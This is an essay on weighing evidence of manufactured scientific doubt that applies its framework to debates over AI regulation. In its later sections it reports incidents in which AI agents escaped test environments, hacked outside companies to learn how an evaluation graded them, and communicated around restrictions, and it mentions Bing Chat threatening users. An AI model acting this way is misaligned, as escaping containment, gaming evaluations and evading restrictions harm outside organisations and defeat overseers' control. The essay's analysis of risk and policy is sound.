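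The internal documents may also overlap with the other findings. If a memo shows that the company privately accepted a study, the outsider may already have counted the company's public silence about that study as ignoring evidence. Suppose the documents are then worth 4 instead of 8. The sum becomes:

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, so the odds are 24 to 4, or 86 percent

The chance that the suspicion is wrong has risen from 5 percent to 14 percent, although the findings are the same. To avoid this mistake, the outsider can ask whether each new finding would be surprising in a sincere speaker who already showed the others. A finding that wouldn't be surprising should count for little. Similarly, ten newspaper articles about one leaked memo count as a single piece of evidence.

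Two findings can occasionally be stronger evidence together than their separate weights imply. If most sincere but stubborn people have no sponsor, as Joseph Weber had none, then stubbornness combined with a hidden sponsor is rarer among sincere speakers than you would estimate by multiplying the rates of each.

The bottom row of the table matters too. The outsider should become less suspicious of a speaker who answers the evidence and proposes a test, because that combination is more common in sincere doubt than in manufactured doubt. An outsider who records only suspicious findings can never become less suspicious.

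### Why a good test can still accuse mostly innocent people

The starting probability should reflect the base rate, which is the share of doubt in the whole group that is manufactured. Suppose 100 people dissent from a scientific conclusion and 10 of them are part of a campaign. A test catches 80 percent of the campaigners and wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest. On average, it will flag 8 campaigners and 13.5 of the others, so only 8 of the 21.5 people it flags, or about 37 percent, are campaigners.

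| Campaigners among 100 dissenters | Share of flagged people who are campaigners |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 50 | 84% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but it produces more false alarms in the upper rows because they contain more sincere people. It is much better at clearing people. In the group with 10 campaigners, it leaves an average of 78.5 people unflagged, only 2 of whom belong to the campaign.

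Nobody knows the real base rates of manufactured doubt, but an outsider can choose a sensible comparison group. Manufactured doubt is presumably more common in trade groups' letters to regulators about their own products than in audience questions at scientific conferences. Someone who has just read a history of the tobacco industry will probably start with too high an estimate, because that history is full of campaigners.

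The starting point can matter as much as the indicators. With the reworked ratios, a person who started at 5 percent would reach 56 percent after all four findings, while one who started at 50 percent would reach 96 percent.

### The missing comparison group

The main weakness of the evidence is that the indicators come from exposed campaigns. Those cases show roughly how often campaigners hide funding or ignore studies, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often sincere dissenters do the same, and hardly anyone has collected that data.

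Exposed campaigns may not be typical. Suppose there were 100 campaigns, 20 left contradictory memos, and historians found out about only those 20. The historians would see contradictory memos in every campaign they studied, although the true rate was one in five. A likelihood ratio based on their sample would be five times too high.

Research on climate arguments has the same gap. In *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, Flack, Cook and colleagues analysed 46 claims, including that Antarctica isn't melting and that green jobs don't work. For each claim, they took about 20 paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs and rewrote the typical argument as premises and a conclusion. If the conclusion didn't follow, they added the unstated premise that would make it follow. They then looked for fallacies and found at least one in every claim.

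That may be a fair judgement of those 46 claims, but nobody ran the method on a set of sound dissenting arguments. If it also found fallacies in 90 percent of those, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1.

There is some reason to expect false alarms. In 42 of the 46 cases, Flack and colleagues had to add an unstated premise, and the added premises always contained a fallacy. The same would happen with a lot of good science. "Lung cancer patients smoke more than other people, so smoking causes lung cancer" follows only if everything that is more common among patients causes their disease, which is false. Scientists deal with this by drawing tentative conclusions and ruling out other explanations. But Flack and colleagues replaced any tentative argument they came across with another example. They also dropped a claim they consider open to legitimate scholarly debate, that carbon capture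 is unproven, because they had too few paragraphs about it.

For a better comparison, researchers would choose the dissenters before anyone knows who is right. They could collect every objection to a regulator's proposals in one year, remove the names, check each one against the indicators, and return to the list when later evidence has settled some of the questions. This would be slow, and some campaigns would never be discovered, but it would be a fair test of the indicators.

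### Barry Marshall and the cause of ulcers

In the early 1980s most specialists blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor in Perth, Australia, and Robin Warren, a pathologist, suspected a spiral bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In a study of 100 patients, they found it in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, though about half of the patients with normal stomachs had it too. They were right, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. But at the time, an outsider checking for manufactured doubt would have had several reasons to suspect Marshall.

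One was money. In *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, a 2008 interview with the Australian Academy of Science, Marshall says that a little of his early funding came from antibiotic makers. In Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, he recalls that the maker of a bismuth ulcer medicine helped him present his work in Brussels. In 1985 he began a partnership with Procter & Gamble, which makes Pepto-Bismol, another bismuth product. Marshall had found that bismuth killed the bacteria, so these companies stood to gain if he was right.

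Procter & Gamble was also the largest client of Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that had run the cigarette companies' campaign. Marshall seems to think this explains his publicity in the United States, including stories in Reader's Digest and the National Enquirer.

Some of the publicity about Barry Marshall went further than his evidence. In 1984 he drank a culture of H. pylori and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. He remembers headlines about a doctor who experimented on himself and cured an ulcer, and Discover still runs a headline that he gave himself one. An outsider who compared the press coverage with his research would have found stronger claims in the press, which suited his sponsors.

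Marshall's manner didn't help. Walter Peterson, a former sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his critics the "Acid Mafia". Plenty of sincere people are zealous, so zeal is a poor indicator.

Marshall does much better on evidence and tests. He had tried and failed to infect pigs, mice and rats, which was a reason to doubt him, so he drank the bacteria himself. He told the Australian Academy of Science that if nothing had happened, he would probably have been wrong and would have gone into private practice. Sceptics objected that ulcers might make people easier to infect, so researchers needed to show that killing the bacteria cured the ulcers. In one US trial the doctors could tell which treatment was which, so a critic could still attribute the cures to encouragement. An Austrian team then ran a trial in which neither doctors nor patients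 knew who was getting real antibiotics. In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the treatment.

With the illustrative ratios, an outsider who started with a 20 percent chance that Marshall's doubt was manufactured, and counted his ties as undisclosed, would raise it to 33 percent. The publicity came through the same sponsor, so it shouldn't count again at full strength. Marshall also answered the evidence and proposed a test, which has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the chance to 17 percent, close to where the outsider started. The indicators would not have settled whether Marshall's doubt was sincere, and they couldn't have shown what causes ulcers.

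His opponents also had good reasons for doubt. Kimball Atwood, a doctor who writes for Science-Based Medicine, points out that reducing stomach acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back after treatment stopped, but acid still seemed the obvious cause. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that researchers had largely given up on infection as an explanation before 1954. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. The usual history instead credits the change to a single large study in 1954, which found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people.

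Drugs that reduce stomach acid earned their makers billions of dollars, and Marshall says the companies paid for research meant to prove him wrong. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, some manufactured doubt was mixed with a large amount of sincere but mistaken doubt.

Marshall is also a favorable example, because people remember dissenters who won. Atwood describes a harder case. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. He patented his own pill, claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients, relied on their testimonials and never identified the bacteria. The authorities refused to approve the pill, and a medical disciplinary committee fined him in 1968. He had proposed a trial with 100 patients, half of whom would take his pill, and complained that he could understand the refusal to approve it but not the refusal to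 test it.

His treatment probably worked. But Atwood notes that Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor whose unorthodox regimen Atwood considers quackery, also relied on testimonials, found political allies and asked for trials. The two men look alike on most outward signs. In such cases, an outsider learns more from a modest trial of the treatment than from further study of the person asking for the trial.

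### Whether coders and language models agree

A likelihood ratio is of little use if two people checking the same text disagree about whether the indicator is present. The two people who coded ExxonMobil's documents agreed well, but they only had to judge whether each document acknowledged or doubted a narrow claim, which is easier than judging whether an argument is misleading.

The annotators for *Missci* (2024) looked for fallacies in arguments that misrepresent scientific papers. Their agreement on the type of fallacy, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52, compared with about 0.85 for the ExxonMobil pair. On average, an annotator found 72.5 percent of the faulty steps in the combined list.

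For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), crowd workers wrote news comments that were supposed to contain a particular fallacy, and annotators sometimes identified a different one. One of the two experts also consistently found more fallacies than the other. A difference like that can change the verdict on a whole group. If a stricter coder wrongly flagged 30 percent of sincere dissenters instead of 15, and still caught 8 of the 10 campaigners, campaigners would fall from 37 to 23 percent of the people flagged.

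Agreement is better for broad categories. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), trained annotators sorted social media posts by type of climate claim. Each pair's agreement was between 0.75 and 0.82 on another scale that corrects for chance. But on one rare label, for posts that blame human activities other than greenhouse gases, their agreement was no better than chance, though scores for rare labels can be misleadingly low. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether to code a post's accurate statement or the meaning its hashtag seemed to imply. They settled such cases by choosing the more cautious reading, which is also a good rule for anyone looking for manufactured doubt.

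Language models can apply a rule to thousands of texts, but they learn the rule from human labels. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) reports a model with an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of labelled fallacies it found, and 1 is perfect. Two earlier projects scored 0.21 and 0.29, though on different data and partly different fallacies. The newer model did well on cherry picking, at 0.77.

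Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one would probably score higher, but the test would still lack a comparison group of honest criticism. A model could agree perfectly with human annotators on misinformation and still find cherry picking in half of all honest criticism. Anyone who wants to use one should first test it on sound dissent and on arguments from both sides of the dispute.

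### When the accusation suppresses criticism

Some critics think that talk of manufactured doubt does more to silence people than to inform them. Schachtman Law's blog post *Manufacturing Consent* makes this case against David Michaels and others. It describes a double standard in how opponents treat scientists with industry ties. They call these scientists' criticism of a study corrupt, but treat their acceptance that a product is harmful as an admission forced by the evidence.

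Part of that difference is reasonable, since a finding that hurts its sponsor deserves extra trust. But if we treat all criticism from industry as corrupt and all agreement as a forced admission, nothing an industry scientist says can count in a product's favour. The same standard should apply to experts who earn money from lawsuits against manufacturers.

According to Schachtman Law, the accusers also assume the conclusion in dispute. The worked example is open to this error, because the finding that a speaker "ignores evidence" deserves a ratio of 3 only if the evidence is good. An outsider who is wrong about the science will think that every sceptic is ignoring evidence and demanding needless tests, so several indicators will fail together. Judging the claim before the campaign reduces this risk but can't remove it for someone who has to rely on experts.

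The blog's broadest point is that science needs doubt, and the base-rate example supports it. If somebody publicly accused everyone the test flagged, most of the accused would be sincere, and some might not raise objections again. The author also attacks motives, referring to a "lawsuit industry" and citing a comparison between environmentalists and fascists. These attacks weaken the post, but they don't refute its argument that science needs doubt.

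Companies can suppress research with accusations of their own. Wagner (2005), a law professor, describes in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* a US law, the Data Quality Act, that lets people challenge the scientific information an agency publishes. Companies affected by a review of the weedkiller atrazine used it to argue that the Environmental Protection Agency should exclude studies by Tyrone Hayes, a Berkeley scientist who had found hormonal effects in frogs. One of their objections was that the agency had not approved his methods, although it had not yet approved any methods for such research. Wagner adds that the law exempted much of companies' own research. Researchers whose work threatened an industry therefore faced more scrutiny than the industry did.

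### Matching the action to the confidence

How sure an outsider needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Inductive risk gives a simple rule. It makes sense to act when the chance that the doubt is manufactured is higher than:

(harm of acting wrongly) ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly failing to act)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as letting a campaign pass, making an accusation requires 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent, confidence. Asking a question does much less harm, so it requires much less confidence. The weights below are again illustrative, and people who weigh the harms differently should change them.

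| Action | Harm of acting wrongly, if wrongly failing to act counts as 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for disclosure of funding and data | 1/9 | 10% |
| Seek a review by specialists without ties | 1/2 | 33% |
| Discount the claim | 3/2 | 60% |
| Say publicly that the doubt is manufactured | 9 | 90% |

Disclosure takes little work if everyone has to provide it, but answering demands like those Michael Mann received is burdensome, so the low threshold covers only ordinary questions. A review is the right step for much of what a test flags. Wagner notes that scientists already ask for extra review when there are signs that a sponsor controlled the research.

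Discounting a claim means giving it less weight, and it is possible to work out roughly how much less. Suppose a sincere expert is as reliable as Goldman's expert X, and so calls a chemical safe 80 percent of the time when it is safe and 20 percent of the time when it isn't (a ratio of 4). A campaigner would call the chemical safe either way. If there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker is a campaigner, the calculation is:

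- Chance of hearing "safe" if the chemical is safe: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
- Chance of hearing "safe" if it is harmful: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.35, so the reassurance is very weak evidence. At 17 percent, the figure for Marshall, the ratio would be about 2.5. Both ratios are above 1, so a suspicious reassurance is still weak evidence of safety, not evidence of harm. If the speaker offers an argument that the outsider can check, the outsider should check it and worry less about who made it.

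A public accusation should come with specific evidence, such as internal documents that contradict public claims. A high number is not enough, because it rests on guesses. The accused should also have a chance to reply.

Official penalties need an even stricter test. Wagner would penalise people for challenging a study only if they had no good-faith basis. Those who challenge in good faith and lose would repay the agency's costs, which would make harassment more expensive but could also deter critics without much money. She also proposes that scientific organisations set up balanced panels to investigate attacks on research, publish their findings and defend unfairly disparaged scientists. These panels could also protect honest critics accused of manufacturing doubt.

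## Testing arguments that AI risk is too uncertain to regulate

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies building the largest AI models to test them and guard against catastrophic misuse. Many opponents said the danger was too uncertain to justify a law. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

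*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and argues that industries have often used demands for evidence to delay regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many people calling for "evidence-based" rules in 2024 doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. They may still have been right about the evidence, so this section examines the evidence first.

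### What is settled and what is open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly while evidence about its harms arrives slowly, so governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. The report recommends no particular policy.

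"Is AI risk proven?" contains several questions, as "Is AZT dangerous?" did in South Africa.

| Question | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks? | Settled: yes |
| Can AI agents attack outside computers without instructions? | Settled: yes, since July 2026 |
| Do researchers understand how AI models work inside? | Settled: only poorly |
| Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon? | Open: in 2025 several developers could not rule it out |
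| Could AI escape human control with no clear way back? | Open: the systems of 2025 lacked the ability |
| How likely is human extinction, or something comparable? | Open: estimates run from 0 to 100 percent |
| Which rules are worth their cost? | Partly a political choice |

The second answer comes from an incident at OpenAI. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators describe how the company's models left their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without being told to.

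Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose mean estimate was 50.5 percent before it began. People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most.

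According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ about tenfold, which is still a much smaller gap than the one between the two camps in the forecasting project on AI risk. The same study asked 241 language models from 33 developers for their estimates. The median was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who copy one another, this agreement adds little evidence, because the models learned from much the same human writing and one would probably repeat another's mistake.

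In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025 and could read one another's anonymous reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. They still put five risks above 10 percent with practical precautions in place.

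That study defined "catastrophe" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would count even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

Even so, this much uncertainty is not enough reason to reject regulation. Under the earlier rule for matching action to confidence, a precaution that works and costs a tenth as much as the harm it prevents is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 9 percent. Someone who opposes the precaution has to argue that it costs more, that it won't work, or that the experts' estimates are far too high, and any of these may be true.

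### Andreessen Horowitz and the "black box"

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote to the US president and submitted evidence to the UK House of Lords. In both, it noted that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how a model arrives at its output. The firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, were among those who signed the letter to the president.

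Opponents of regulation usually say that people know too little, but the firm overstated what researchers knew, which removed a reason for caution. Strictly speaking, this false certainty was not manufactured doubt. The same checks are still useful, because the statement could make a danger look smaller than the evidence warranted.

Specialists rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, called it "massively against the scientific consensus", according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article attacking the firm's lobbying. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Nanda as saying that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". That page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both sources are hostile to the firm, but Bengio and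 colleagues still described the inner workings of models as "poorly understood" more than two years after the statement.

A demonstration from December 2024 gives an idea of what researchers could do a year after the firm said the problem was solved. Language models of the time often said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, and a research lab called Transluce explained why one small model made this mistake. The researchers found that some of the parts of the model that were most active as it gave this answer were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. (As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9.) When they suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

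Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later admitted, when questioned, that it wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". These admissions count in their favour. But Lovely reports that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months afterwards, and If Anyone Builds It reports no known correction to either government. If that is right, the retraction reached only people following the argument online, and not those deciding on regulation, who had heard the original claim.

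Casado was open about his firm's financial interest, telling Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" In a post that December, he argued that governments should add new rules only once they understood the marginal risks of AI, meaning those beyond the risks of existing computer systems. This condition has no deadline and no threshold for how much understanding would be enough. He wrote that the discussion so far was about "research questions and hypotheticals".

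In 2023 the firm had played down the need for rules, arguing that researchers understood the models. A year later its partner opposed new rules, arguing that people did not yet understand the risks. One person could believe both, since understanding a model differs from understanding its effects on society. But the recommendation stayed the same while the reasons changed, as happened with the tobacco companies. SB 1047 asked developers for "reasonable assurance", which its text said did not mean certainty, but the firm said the bill would make them prove that nobody could possibly use their models for certain dangerous purposes.

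The black-box claim was false, and the evidence for that is about as clear as an outsider can get. It is less certain that the firm overstated the science to protect its investments. With the worked example's starting point of 20 percent and its ratio of 3 for ignoring evidence, the chance is 43 percent. But the starting point should probably be higher for investors lobbying about their own investments, and starting at 50 percent gives 75 percent. That is enough to discount the firm's technical assurances, but too little to accuse it of deliberate deception, especially since Carmack's explanation suggests that some signatories were merely careless. Anyone can still say publicly that the claim was false, whatever the firm's motive.

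### Seventeen researchers and five company ties

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues took a more careful position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published on 24 September 2024 while Newsom was considering SB 1047. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

Most of what they said about the evidence was accurate. They called scientific understanding of AI risks quite limited, but they didn't dismiss the danger. They listed biological and extreme risks among the subjects for research, and thought much more powerful and risky models were likely "in the near future".

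The recommendation was vaguer. They did not say which policies count as highly committal or how much evidence would meet the standard, so an opponent of almost any bill could quote them against it. They warned that legislating without a clear understanding could do more harm than good, but set no limit on how long to wait.

Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article listed Joelle Pineau under McGill University, for example, but she was also vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the views were their own, but they still didn't name the companies.

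Casper and colleagues call the five signatories' undisclosed company ties a red flag, and a legislator would certainly have wanted to know about them. But company ties are so common among AI academics that five in seventeen is not surprising. Twelve other people signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues reported no hidden ties for them. The failure to disclose the ties is more informative than the ties themselves, particularly because someone had evidently already raised the matter.

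One of the five, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had been blunter about SB 1047 in an opinion piece for Fortune, writing that its shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", meaning people who share and adapt freely available models. Lovely calls this false, because the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Li also did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. But the opinion piece was about the bill's drawbacks and the joint article was about the evidence of risk, so they don't contradict each other. The other sixteen authors aren't responsible for the opinion piece.

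The group's later work is strong evidence against the idea that it wanted only delay. After the veto, Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes led a report on frontier AI policy for Newsom, which Rishi Bommasani helped write. Published in June 2025, it favoured transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, outside assessment and incident reporting. A month later, many of the same people published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) in *Science*. They argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to gather evidence faster. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they also proposed that governments help scientists work towards a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

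The 2024 article does moderately well on the questions about a proposed test. It sets four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. The blueprint is the most useful because it would set out in advance which capability or harm should lead to which rule. But the article leaves the blueprint to future meetings and gives no date for any milestone. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when the milestones had been met, and that an existing database of AI risks arguably met the first one before the article appeared.

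The starting chance that the doubt is manufactured is again 20 percent, and the undisclosed ties double the odds. If the undated research programme counts as a proposed test, the combined ratio for answering evidence and proposing a test is 0.4, and the chance becomes 17 percent. If it doesn't count, the ratio is 0.7 and the chance is 26 percent. Both results are probably too high, since the 20 percent starting figure was meant for a trade group writing about its own product. Either way, it is reasonable to ask the authors to name the companies, but not to dismiss what they wrote.

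### Rules that gather evidence

Casper and colleagues also want evidence, but they object to demanding it before passing any rules, because some rules would produce it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require disclosures such as nutrition labels.

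They don't expect the evidence to accumulate without such rules, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down hazards, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. Without a duty to keep safety records, a company that looks carefully for dangers can end up in a worse legal position than one that doesn't.

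A lack of past disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded during launch. Nine successes in a row would happen 39 percent of the time if the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 per launch, and 91 percent of the time if it was 1 in 100. The nine successes therefore favoured the safer figure by only about 2.4 to 1.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would gather evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI institute. Some of their proposals resemble those in the article they criticise.

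| Subject | Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | Casper and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A register of advanced models | It might improve transparency | Governments can require it |
| Rules that apply above a certain computing power | The thresholds have no solid evidence behind them and need study | They are good enough for process rules |
| Tests before release | Researchers and developers should look for dangerous abilities | Developers should have to get an independent assessment |
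| Harm after release | Somebody should monitor and report it | Developers should have to report serious incidents promptly |

The main difference is that Casper and colleagues would require these steps without waiting for more research. They thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another author of the 2024 article, for discussions, so the two sides were in contact.

The argument is most convincing for measures that place little burden on companies. If a government makes the wrong company register a model, that company does some unnecessary paperwork, a burden Casper and colleagues call practically negligible. An independent assessment is more demanding because outsiders need time, skilled staff and access to trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out risk assessments. Those promises make the burden less of a concern for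 the largest companies, but a rule that is easy for them to follow could still be hard for a smaller competitor.

Some developers also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want. Anyone who asks for more evidence but opposes every such measure and offers no alternative does badly on the last of the five questions about a proposed test.

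### Matching quotations and counting tactics

Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which are hard to tell apart with their subjects blacked out. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Lofgren complained in the letter of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action" on the climate.

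Similar wording shows little, because honest people use the same sentences. A doctor who said in 1998 that there was too little evidence to stop using the MMR vaccine would have sounded the same, and would have been right. Blacking out the subject of a quote also hides how strong the evidence was at the time, which is what a reader most needs to know. By 1965 researchers had followed tens of thousands of smokers and counted their deaths, while in 2024 nobody had a comparable record of deaths from advanced AI. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing hasty conclusions from quotes taken out of context.

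It is more useful to check the claims in Lofgren's letter. Lovely reports that Lofgren and the other representatives wrote that SB 1047 would require companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. A co-sponsor of the bill replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. On the evidence of risk, Safe Secure AI (2024), which supported the bill, answered that the bill was aimed at new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids or banks, and that leading developers acknowledged these risks.

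Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, also compares AI companies with the tobacco industry but points out that some leaders of AI companies, unlike the cigarette companies, draw attention to the risks of their own technology. They may have selfish reasons for that too.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), counts tactics instead of matching quotations. It lists 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, that can lead to corporate capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. The study used 25 news articles to check the list and 75 from Reuters to see how common the mechanisms were. It found 249 instances across the 100 articles.

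The study shows that journalists have reported a wide range of these tactics, and an outsider can use its list to see what to look for. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles date from around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. One would expect companies to be lobbying at such events, so the study can't show how common capture is. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and do not claim to measure the extent of capture. One of the researchers said that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

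Another problem with using the study as evidence of manufactured doubt is that the most frequent justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These are claims about the drawbacks of regulation, and someone who accepts that AI is dangerous could make any of them. The study also has no comparison group of people who oppose the same rules but have no stake in them. Some of them would presumably also say, sometimes correctly, that regulation stifles innovation.

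### Which risks are still hypothetical

Lofgren and Casado both called the risks hypothetical in 2024. That was and still is accurate for mass casualties, but the evidence on some of the steps that might lead to them has changed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers therefore could not honestly give assurances that the models wouldn't help, though this does not prove that they would have.

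The events of July 2026 were more direct. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) adds that Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one.

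On 30 July, ARI (2026), a group campaigning for AI regulation, published a letter to the president that said, "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot." Higgins (2026) disagreed in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that commentators had accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its products were.

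Both descriptions can be true. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company when nobody had asked them to. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control, and the incidents fall well short of that. Before July 2026 an honest person could call unprompted attacks on outside companies hypothetical, but anyone who does so now is ignoring the evidence from these incidents.

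The writer Rutger Bregman used to agree with critics who called AI a con, and thought that young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he now says that those who warned of danger have been repeatedly right for a decade. Track records are good evidence, but he compares two loosely defined groups, which makes it easy to remember one side's successes and the other's failures. He may be overcorrecting, as Muller perhaps did on climate.

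In the US, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Warner and four other senators complained that the administration was applying its oversight unpredictably. A voluntary review is a modest step, but it is a way to gather evidence before the danger is proven.

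Higgins remained sceptical and gave a specific reason, which is also a legitimate response to new evidence. Judging Casado, Lofgren or Newsom on this indicator requires looking at what each has said since July 2026, because their 2024 statements predate the new evidence.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

The fullest public revision comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they wrote that estimating the probability of risk from AGI (AI with abilities as general as a person's) is "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. They also argued that governments should not act on speculative estimates.

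Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but object to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tried to clear up misunderstandings and compared their view with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

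People who argue that AI risk is too uncertain to regulate have a point about calibration, since estimates that run from 0 to 100 percent can't all be well founded. Their doubt is within the range of expert opinion, so disagreeing with the majority doesn't count against them. But a government that waits for better data is also taking a risk, and it needs at least a rough idea of how large that risk is.

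Narayanan also signed the 2024 article on evidence-based policy but was not one of the five authors with undisclosed ties. He and Kapoor are both known for their thesis and are turning it into a book, so they would lose something by abandoning it. They have worked with people who disagree with them. Kapoor was in the writing group for the International AI Safety Report, alongside Casper and Bommasani, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI.

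After the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay in which they described what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

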